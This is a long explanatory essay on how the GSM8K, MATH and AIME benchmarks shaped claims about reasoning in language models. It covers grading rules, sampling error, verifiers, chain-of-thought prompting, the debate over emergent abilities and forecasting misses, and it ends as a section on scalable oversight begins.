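# How math benchmarks shaped beliefs about reasoning in language models, 2021 to 2026

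## The two datasets of 2021 and how they are scored

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can write an answer to a question by adding one token at a time. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Much of the argument over whether these models can reason has relied on two benchmarks from 2021. GSM8K, from the company OpenAI, consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, consists of problems from high-school competitions. Model developers later added a third test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which was designed for people.

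A score on any of these tests is the percentage of problems a model answers correctly. People usually use it to support a wider claim, such as that one model reasons better than another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided this inference into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving short-answer word problems, the metric is an exact match with the answer key, and the claim is what people conclude about a model's reasoning. How well the claim holds depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. If construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant to the claim or even misleading.

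### What the problems look like

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many cookies each person eats. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6. No single step is hard, but the solver has to work out which operations to use and in what order, and has to know that a dozen is twelve, which the problem does not state. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They write that its problems take two to eight such steps and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

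Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) to test whether models could pick a useful approach out of many and chain the steps together. They contrasted this with "plug-and-chug" calculation, which models could already do. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver has to count the different pairs he could pick. With four colors, he can pick two different ones in 6 ways, and the only matching pair is two yellows, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is easier than in Beth's problem. The difficulty is in seeing that the problem splits into two cases, and a student who treats all six marbles as distinct will get 15.

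The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which sets the AIME, describes it as a three-hour exam with 15 questions, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, two easier exams. It sets two versions of the AIME a year, and a student may sit only one. Benchmark users combine both, which gives 30 problems. Whole-number answers are easy to grade by machine and make blind guessing nearly useless. The next exam in the series, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for written proofs over nine hours, which can't be graded by comparing numbers.

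### From a written solution to a score

Both 2021 datasets use final-answer grading, which counts a solution as correct if its last number or expression matches the answer key, regardless of the steps before it. In MATH, the answer sits inside a "boxed" command in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a program extracts it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules for matching equivalent answers. The grader treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignores missing units, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order.

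These rules differ between grading programs. *Skywork-Math* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several programs on MATH and found that the rules for extracting the answer could alone change accuracy by up to 5 points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found a much larger effect on GSM8K, even though its whole-number answers should make it safer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the GSM8K test once and scored the saved responses under three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%. Accepting only a number that followed the dataset's answer marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

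The limit on response length can distort a score even more. In Verma's tests, the same model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. Most of the answers marked wrong at the shorter limit were solutions that the software had cut off before the end. A careful evaluator would notice these cutoffs, which readers cannot detect from the percentage alone.

Final-answer grading also accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and no extraction rule can fix this. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which a and b are positive numbers, a is larger than b, ab = 8, and the task is to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). A valid solution rewrites the expression as (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8. Their model wrote a string of inequalities that do not follow from one another, reached an expression that still contained a variable, and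 set it equal to 8, so the scoring rule counts its solution as correct.

A model that chooses its tokens partly at random produces different solutions on different tries, so researchers also need a way to turn many tries into one score. In a majority vote, the model attempts the problem many times and its most common final answer counts. Choosing an answer this way doesn't require an answer key, so it also works on problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

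The measure called pass@k needs the key. It is the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it, in a study of programs that models write. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

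where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains only wrong ones. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all problems. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The more obvious estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that estimates of this kind are biased.

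The same model scored 0.3 on a single try. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things, because pass@k assumes that somebody can recognize the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle. In their experiment, 100 samples from one model included a working program for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the sample with the model's highest average confidence in its tokens, it solved 44.5%.

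### How far chance moves a score

The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the problems its makers might have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy p on n problems, the usual estimate of this sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). As a rule of thumb, the true accuracy is within two standard errors of the measured accuracy about 95% of the time.

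| Test | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| AIME, both exams of a year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points | 4.0 points |

A model that solves half the problems on the AIME has a plausible range of roughly 32% to 68%. Some published results omit error bars, but those that include them show similar uncertainty. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a page from a public collection of evaluation code, gives two small OpenAI models scores of 40% and 77%, with standard errors of 9.1 and 7.9 points. That 37-point gap is safe to read as a real difference, but a ten-point gap would not be.

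A model's score also varies from run to run because of randomness in how it generates answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three math tests, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes the computer's random choices. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and the 2024 AIME was among the most variable tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which gives a steadier estimate for the 30 AIME problems but doesn't show how the model would do on 30 others. On retesting, several training methods with reported gains on the AIME scored within the range that the model reached by chance without that training. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

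Sampling error also helps explain why benchmarks saturate, meaning that top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. At 95% on GSM8K, two models must differ by about 1.7 points before the gap is distinguishable from chance, assuming independent errors, and only 5 points remain above them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) judges saturation by comparing the spread among the top five models with the standard error of the difference. It found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. The paper distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum, because a new kind of model may spread those scores out again.

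Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can raise a score without any gain in ability, and a public dataset that includes solutions is especially vulnerable to it. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. They still call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math, but they ask for more clarity about the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning." Success on the AIME does not predict how a model copes with large numbers, because students take the exam without calculators and its problems are written with numbers that are easy to handle.

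A broad claim about reasoning also needs evidence of transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 2.5 million synthetic problems generated from seed problems that included none of GSM8K's training set, and their best model on GSM8K still scored 83.9%. This is modest transfer, from one kind of school math to another. They suggest that the easier MATH problems require about the same skill as GSM8K.

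### Why researchers built GSM8K and MATH

MATH came first, in March 2021. By then larger models were solving most text benchmarks with no change of method, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a benchmark that greater size alone would not solve. The existing math tests were unsuitable. Some consisted of routine calculation, and models had already passed 95% on a set of symbolic integrals. Others required proofs in formal languages, and translating advanced mathematics into those languages takes people a lot of work. Competition problems offered hard questions in ordinary mathematical English with answers that a program could check. The group collected 12,500 from the AMC exams, the AIME and other contests spanning decades, and set 5,000 aside as the test. Each problem has a full worked solution, one of seven subject labels and a difficulty level from 1 to 5, with the AIME problems at level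 5.

The models scored only between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test. The best of them, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored about 15% on the easiest level and 4% on the hardest.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who released GSM8K in October 2021, considered MATH too difficult because scores were so low that it was hard to tell whether a new method had helped. They wanted problems that were hard for the largest models of the day but not hopeless, and they found fault with the existing easier datasets. The first collections of word problems were small. AQuA-RAT had 100,000 problems, but many followed the same templates and the written solutions were poor. MathQA, a corrected portion of AQuA-RAT, still had inconsistencies in around 30% of its data. Ape210K had 210,000 problems, but they were in Chinese and came without solutions in words. ASDiv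 was varied and clean, but it had only 2,300 problems, most of them shorter than OpenAI wanted.

Templates matter because a model that has learned one can fill in new numbers without understanding the story. OpenAI therefore paid people to write new problems. Freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the first thousand, and the data-labeling company Surge AI organized the rest. The writers could start from suggestions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. A program compared problems and warned writers who were repeating themselves. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped any whose answers disagreed. In a second check of a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, and Cobbe and colleagues took that as their estimate of the share with serious errors. They added that subtler errors might be more common, and later audits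 have looked for them. The finished set holds about 8,500 problems.

OpenAI also wanted to use the dataset to study reasoning. When it announced the dataset, it wrote that producing correct arguments and recognizing incorrect ones were key challenges on the way to more general AI, and that grade-school math was "an ideal testbed" for both because the concepts are simple but a single mistake partway through ruins the whole solution. That is a reasonable case for using the problems to study how errors spread. It does not establish that a model that avoids mistakes in grade-school math will also avoid them in a legal argument, and the announcement offered no evidence on that.

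Both teams also tested people. OpenAI gave problems from GSM8K to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%; its best system scored 55%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%), missing the other two because of arithmetic errors. These baselines are rough, since OpenAI did not report how many children took part and, with only 20 problems, the standard error on the 40% is about 11 points. Still, they show that the models of 2021 were much closer to the human scores on GSM8K, where a system was 5 points behind the children, than on MATH, where the best model was more than 30 points behind the student who disliked mathematics.

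### The verifier experiment

The 55% came from a method that Cobbe and colleagues introduced along with the dataset to address a weakness in language models. A model writes its solution one token at a time and has no built-in way to go back, so an early mistake carries through to the end. The model's confidence is little help in catching such mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested this with GPT-2 on MATH. The model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 68.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

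OpenAI's remedy was a verifier, a second model trained to estimate the probability that a proposed solution is correct. The team first fine-tuned, or further trained, a GPT-3 model called the "generator" on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs, or passes through the data. They stopped there because with more training the generator's solutions become too similar, and fewer problems get at least one correct solution. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The team trained the verifier on these labeled solutions for one epoch. For each test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

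The models also had a calculator. OpenAI marked each calculation in the training solutions, and when a model wrote such a mark during the test, ordinary software filled in the result. The models therefore achieved their 2021 scores with help on arithmetic, which GSM8K was not mainly meant to test.

A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier, so adding a verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. When there were few training problems, though, the verifier memorized their answers and did not help.

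Part of the gain could come from many tries, since a system that writes 100 solutions has 100 chances to include a good one, though the verifier still has to find it. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the verifier may often rely on coarse clues to separate good solutions from bad ones, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

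Their test of longer searches fits that reading. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the generator wrote more candidates, up to 400, and then began to fall. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly, and the system returns whichever solution has the highest score. The team reduced this problem by taking a majority vote among the verifier's top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. The 2021 paper treats the decline as a practical limit on search. The decline is also an early measured example of a more general problem with optimizing heavily for an imperfect score.

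The labels were a second limit because they depended on final answers. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning went into the verifier's training data as a good example, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their printed examples, however, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty explanation. The scoring rule counts that low score as an error, although a teacher reading the solution would have agreed with it. This is only one of five hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show that verifiers' scores usually reflect the reasoning.

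### What the scores suggested in 2021

Both teams asked how large a model would have to be to do well if nothing but its size changed. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% would require a model with about 10³⁵ parameters, which nobody could ever build.

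The second number, 10³⁵ parameters, was a very rough estimate. GPT-2 scored 5.4% on MATH with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases, which gives 10³⁵. But the standard error on the 1.5-point gap between the two scores is about half a point. If the larger model had scored half a point higher, the same calculation would have given roughly 10²⁸, and half a point lower would have given 10⁴⁹. The data supported the belief that size alone would not be enough to reach 40% at any realistic scale, but hardly anything more exact.

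Models passed both marks within three years. The best model that Zeng and colleagues described in 2024 scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH with 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size. The training had changed and now included 2.5 million problems and solutions that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had written. This does not quite refute the 2021 papers, because Hendrycks and colleagues had said that progress would require new algorithms, and Cobbe and colleagues used their extrapolation to argue for verifiers. Both numbers applied only if nobody found a better method, so neither was a forecast of when machines would manage the problems.

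Writing out intermediate steps before the answer, now called a chain of thought, greatly improved one model's score on GSM8K but slightly lowered another's on MATH. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when it wrote a full solution first and 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give the answer directly. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.3% when it wrote out a solution and 6.9% when it answered directly.

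The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The GSM8K model was four times as large, worked on easier problems and had its calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowball effect, in which one wrong line leads to another. Training on the dataset's worked solutions did help slightly, raising accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9%. But even when given a whole correct solution except the final answer, a smaller GPT-2 supplied that answer only about 40% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expected written steps to improve accuracy once models made fewer mistakes in them, and the prompting experiments of 2022 tested that expectation on much larger models.

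## 2022 to 2023: step-by-step prompting makes math the standard evidence

The larger models of 2022 confirmed that expectation without further training. A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue. A "few-shot" prompt begins with a few solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to produce without changing its parameters. This worked well for simple questions but badly for math word problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a large improvement by rewriting the answers in the examples.

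### Worked examples in the prompt

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes an example question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The new prompt adds the working: two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. For the full GSM8K prompt, the researchers, all at Google, wrote eight worked examples by hand.

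With the eight worked examples in this prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a gain too large to be chance. GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write programs, from 19.7% to 63.1%. PaLM's score was slightly higher than the 55% of OpenAI's verifier system, but that 1.9-point lead is about one standard error and could easily be chance. On word problems that take a single operation, PaLM already scored 94.1% without the worked examples, and adding them made no difference.

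Wei and colleagues then tested three possible explanations for why the method worked. The first was that the model only needed to write down an equation, so they asked it for just an equation. The second was that producing more tokens gave the model extra computation, so they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation. The third was that the examples only helped the model access relevant knowledge, in which case an explanation should help as much after the answer as before it, so they placed it after. On GSM8K, equations alone helped little, and the other two prompts did about as well as the ordinary one.

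In the most informative control, the model wrote its steps after the answer. Steps raised the score only when they came before the answer, which suggests that the answer depended on them. This does not show that the written steps describe everything the network computed, and Wei and colleagues left open whether it was "actually 'reasoning.'"

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also examined some of the GSM8K solutions from LaMDA, an older Google model. The reasoning was valid in 48 of 50 correct answers, and 23 of 50 wrong answers contained only a small mistake, such as an arithmetic error or one missing step. Grading only the final answer was therefore a fair guide to the reasoning in this sample, though LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the problems, and these were presumably among the easier ones.

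Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model could do much of this step-by-step reasoning without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. A version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It also improved greatly on puzzles about coin flips and the last letters of names.

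Step-by-step prompting produced no such gain on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the rise came from the format of the answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the steps and 52.3% with them. The gain on GSM8K was nearly the same with either wording. Kojima and colleagues suggested that simple prompts might draw out "broad cognitive capabilities," a larger claim than these mixed results support.

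### Voting and mathematical text

Both papers had the model answer each problem once. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had it write 40 solutions and chose the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Majority voting relies on correct solutions agreeing with one another more often than wrong ones, because there are many ways to go wrong. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer turns up as often, the vote will come out right with enough attempts. A weak model gains little from voting. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it suits a math test much better than an essay.

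Google next changed the training text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued PaLM's training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematical notation, and named the result Minerva. On MATH, the largest PaLM scored 8.8% and the largest Minerva 33.6%. A majority vote over 64 solutions raised that score to 50.3%.

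The training text mattered more here than size. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, higher than the score of a PaLM model nearly 70 times as large. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva reached 43.4%, passing the 40% that, according to the 2021 extrapolation, would require 10³⁵ parameters.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level, to check how often it reached correct answers through bad reasoning. They estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. These rough estimates suggest that a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. The team also looked for memorization by searching the training text and altering 20 questions, and found little sign of it.

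### The forecasting contest

Minerva's result also tested how well people could predict AI progress. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June every year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

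Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. A third tested video understanding. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tested whether a model can still classify images after someone has altered them to fool it. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, 57.1% on MMLU, 73.0% on the video test and 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10.

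The result on MATH was 50.3%. Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due, so a deadline one day earlier would have given a much lower figure. The result on MMLU was about 68%. Forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress on videos was somewhat faster than predicted, and on image robustness somewhat slower.

Careless forecasting explains only part of the miss. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be, which made some forecasts too confident. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast without that limit. It put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after a model reached that score. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were too optimistic. When his group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless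 because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

A better explanation is that the forecasters started from a poor measurement. The best published score on MATH, 6.9%, came from GPT-2, which was already an old model in 2021, and few people had tested other models on it. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model publicly available by mid-2022, it scored 19.1% without any new method, well above the forecast of 12.7%. Published scores had fallen behind what available models could do, and a trend drawn through them could not have shown how much scores would rise with better training text and voting.

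The miss made people more willing to predict fast progress. In a larger tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised their forecasts in the later round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The tournament's AI experts expected about 80%. Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and the actual score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median. Within a year, the pace on MATH no longer surprised people who followed it closely. But robustness had lagged, so Steinhardt's contest did not show that AI in general was advancing faster than expected.

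### Does reasoning emerge with scale?

While forecasters were revising their numbers, Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google and elsewhere proposed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing as models grow and then rises sharply. They also applied the term to techniques that help only above a certain model size. Chain-of-thought prompting was one of their main examples, and the GSM8K scores from the original experiments show why.

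| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

In every model family, the worked examples lowered the small model's score and raised the large model's. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The claim that a skill like this could appear without warning drew attention from people working on AI safety, because a dangerous skill might appear the same way.

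Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule could create the jump. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer has L tokens. If the score counts only fully correct answers, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

If p, a model's chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 across a series of models, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 8% to 17%, 33% and 59%. Each step adds 0.1 to p, but the gains in accuracy are 9, 16 and 26 points. The average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The effect on accuracy is much stronger for longer answers. With 50 tokens, a model with p = 0.9 gets 0.5% of answers fully right, and one with p = 0.99 gets 61%.

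Small tests can also make a model seem to lack an ability it has. A model that solves 0.5% of problems will score zero on a 100-problem test about 60% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave credit for partly correct digits, the sharp rise became smooth. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. They also produced artificial "emergence" in small image-processing networks by choosing a scoring rule with a sharp threshold.

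The paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer was less careful in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had raised the scoring objection themselves a year earlier. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, larger models got better at predicting the correct text even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring explanation was incomplete because it did not show why the quality of the intermediate steps improved suddenly.

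Later studies support parts of both positions. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems with several linked steps. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a certain level, then rose sharply. In one set of problems, however, the last step was a simple division, which is too basic to count as an emergent skill. The paper attributes the pattern to errors that build up across steps, much as they do across tokens in Schaeffer's formula.

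On the other side, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted their training text. On two sets of multiple-choice exams, performance turned upward at about the same point whether the score was all-or-nothing or continuous. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects on more practical grounds that partial credit on a word-unscrambling task tracked the number of fully correct answers poorly, so a smooth curve for one would not help predict the other. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores remove some of the jumps and leave others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

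The scoring argument explains a good deal about math word problems. A six-step solution fails if any step fails, so steady improvement in single steps will produce a steep rise in correct final answers. That rise is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but it is still real for users, who need the whole answer to be right. Neither account explains the surprise on MATH, where the largest PaLM still scored 8.8% and the jump came from new training text and voting.

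### Where written steps help

The name "chain-of-thought reasoning" suggested a general skill, and by 2024 many researchers assumed that writing out steps would help with nearly any problem that requires thought. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in two ways. They first searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, for experiments that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers.

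Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with the steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this difference as a success, because writing the steps takes extra computation that a direct method could have used for more attempts.

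Published results may favor methods that worked, so the team also ran its own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but brought little or no gain on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. MMLU covers many subjects, which made its results especially clear. As much as 95% of the improvement there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

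To find out how written steps helped, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, which means solving those equations. The steps helped mostly with execution. Models did even better when they wrote the plan and handed it to an ordinary solver program, so a better tool often already existed for the problems where written steps helped most.

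These results weaken the case for generalizing from GSM8K to reasoning as a whole, and the early papers already contained signs of the problem. In experiments by Wei, Wang and colleagues, worked examples lowered GPT-3's CommonsenseQA score from 79.5% to 73.5%. But a test may require reasoning even if writing out steps doesn't improve the model's score. The model may reason without writing anything down, or the steps may not supply what it lacks.

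The meta-analysis covers prompting, which matters less now. Sprague and colleagues called for models with more training in chain of thought, and developers have since built them. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so users seldom have to ask for one. The 2024 averages don't show how far the benefits of that training transfer beyond math.

### How math became the default test

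The three prompting papers covered more than math. Each used 12 tests, and 17 of the 36 entries were arithmetic. Their abstracts, which are all that many people read, emphasized math more. The first paper's abstract names only one benchmark, GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues gave scores in their abstract for two tests, both arithmetic. Wang and colleagues listed five in theirs, starting with GSM8K, where their gain was largest.

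Evaluation suites and company announcements began using math benchmarks too. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford released in late 2022, included both GSM8K and MATH. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added GSM8K to its public leaderboard in November 2023 and replaced it with the hardest MATH problems the next year. OpenAI included some training problems from both datasets in GPT-4's training data. Sprague and colleagues observed that researchers tested many "reasoning" methods on math alone. They pointed to the French company Mistral, which said it had worked to improve the reasoning of its 2024 model Mistral Large 2 and cited its GSM8K and MATH results as evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how common this practice was across the industry.

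Math left more room to improve than commonsense tests did. PaLM started at 17.9% on GSM8K and 78.1% on CommonsenseQA, and worked examples added 39 points to the first and less than 2 to the second. Anyone with a new prompting method had good reason to lead with the test on which it made the biggest difference. Over time, this would favor math even if nobody believed it represented all reasoning. The usual explanation for math's popularity is that a program can grade GSM8K in moments and prompting experiments are inexpensive because they require no training. Both are also true of multiple-choice commonsense tests, so they cannot be the whole reason. The prestige of competition math may have helped as well, but that is hard to measure.

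In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) warned about this kind of drift just before it began. Their examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a group of English-language tasks. They argued that no finite dataset can stand for a general ability such as "language understanding," and that researchers had assembled ImageNet and GLUE largely from whatever was available. Once a field treats such a test as its goal, people chase small gains on it and companies cite it in their marketing. Microsoft, for example, described a high score on GLUE's successor as "an important milestone toward general AI." Raji and colleagues wanted to keep benchmarks for measuring well-defined tasks and to use error analysis and other methods for broader questions.

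By late 2023, even a rumor about grade-school math could make headlines. That November, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to reinstate him, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Its unnamed sources said some people at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to general AI. One source said Q* could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students, which had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Verge then cited a person who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in March, so solving grade-school problems was not in itself an advance. If Q* was an advance, it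 had to be because of how it solved them, which the reports did not describe.

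## 2022 to 2024: alignment researchers test oversight methods on math

How a model reaches its answers also matters in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In much alignment training, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This stops working once people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker overseer, such as a person, can supervise a more capable system.

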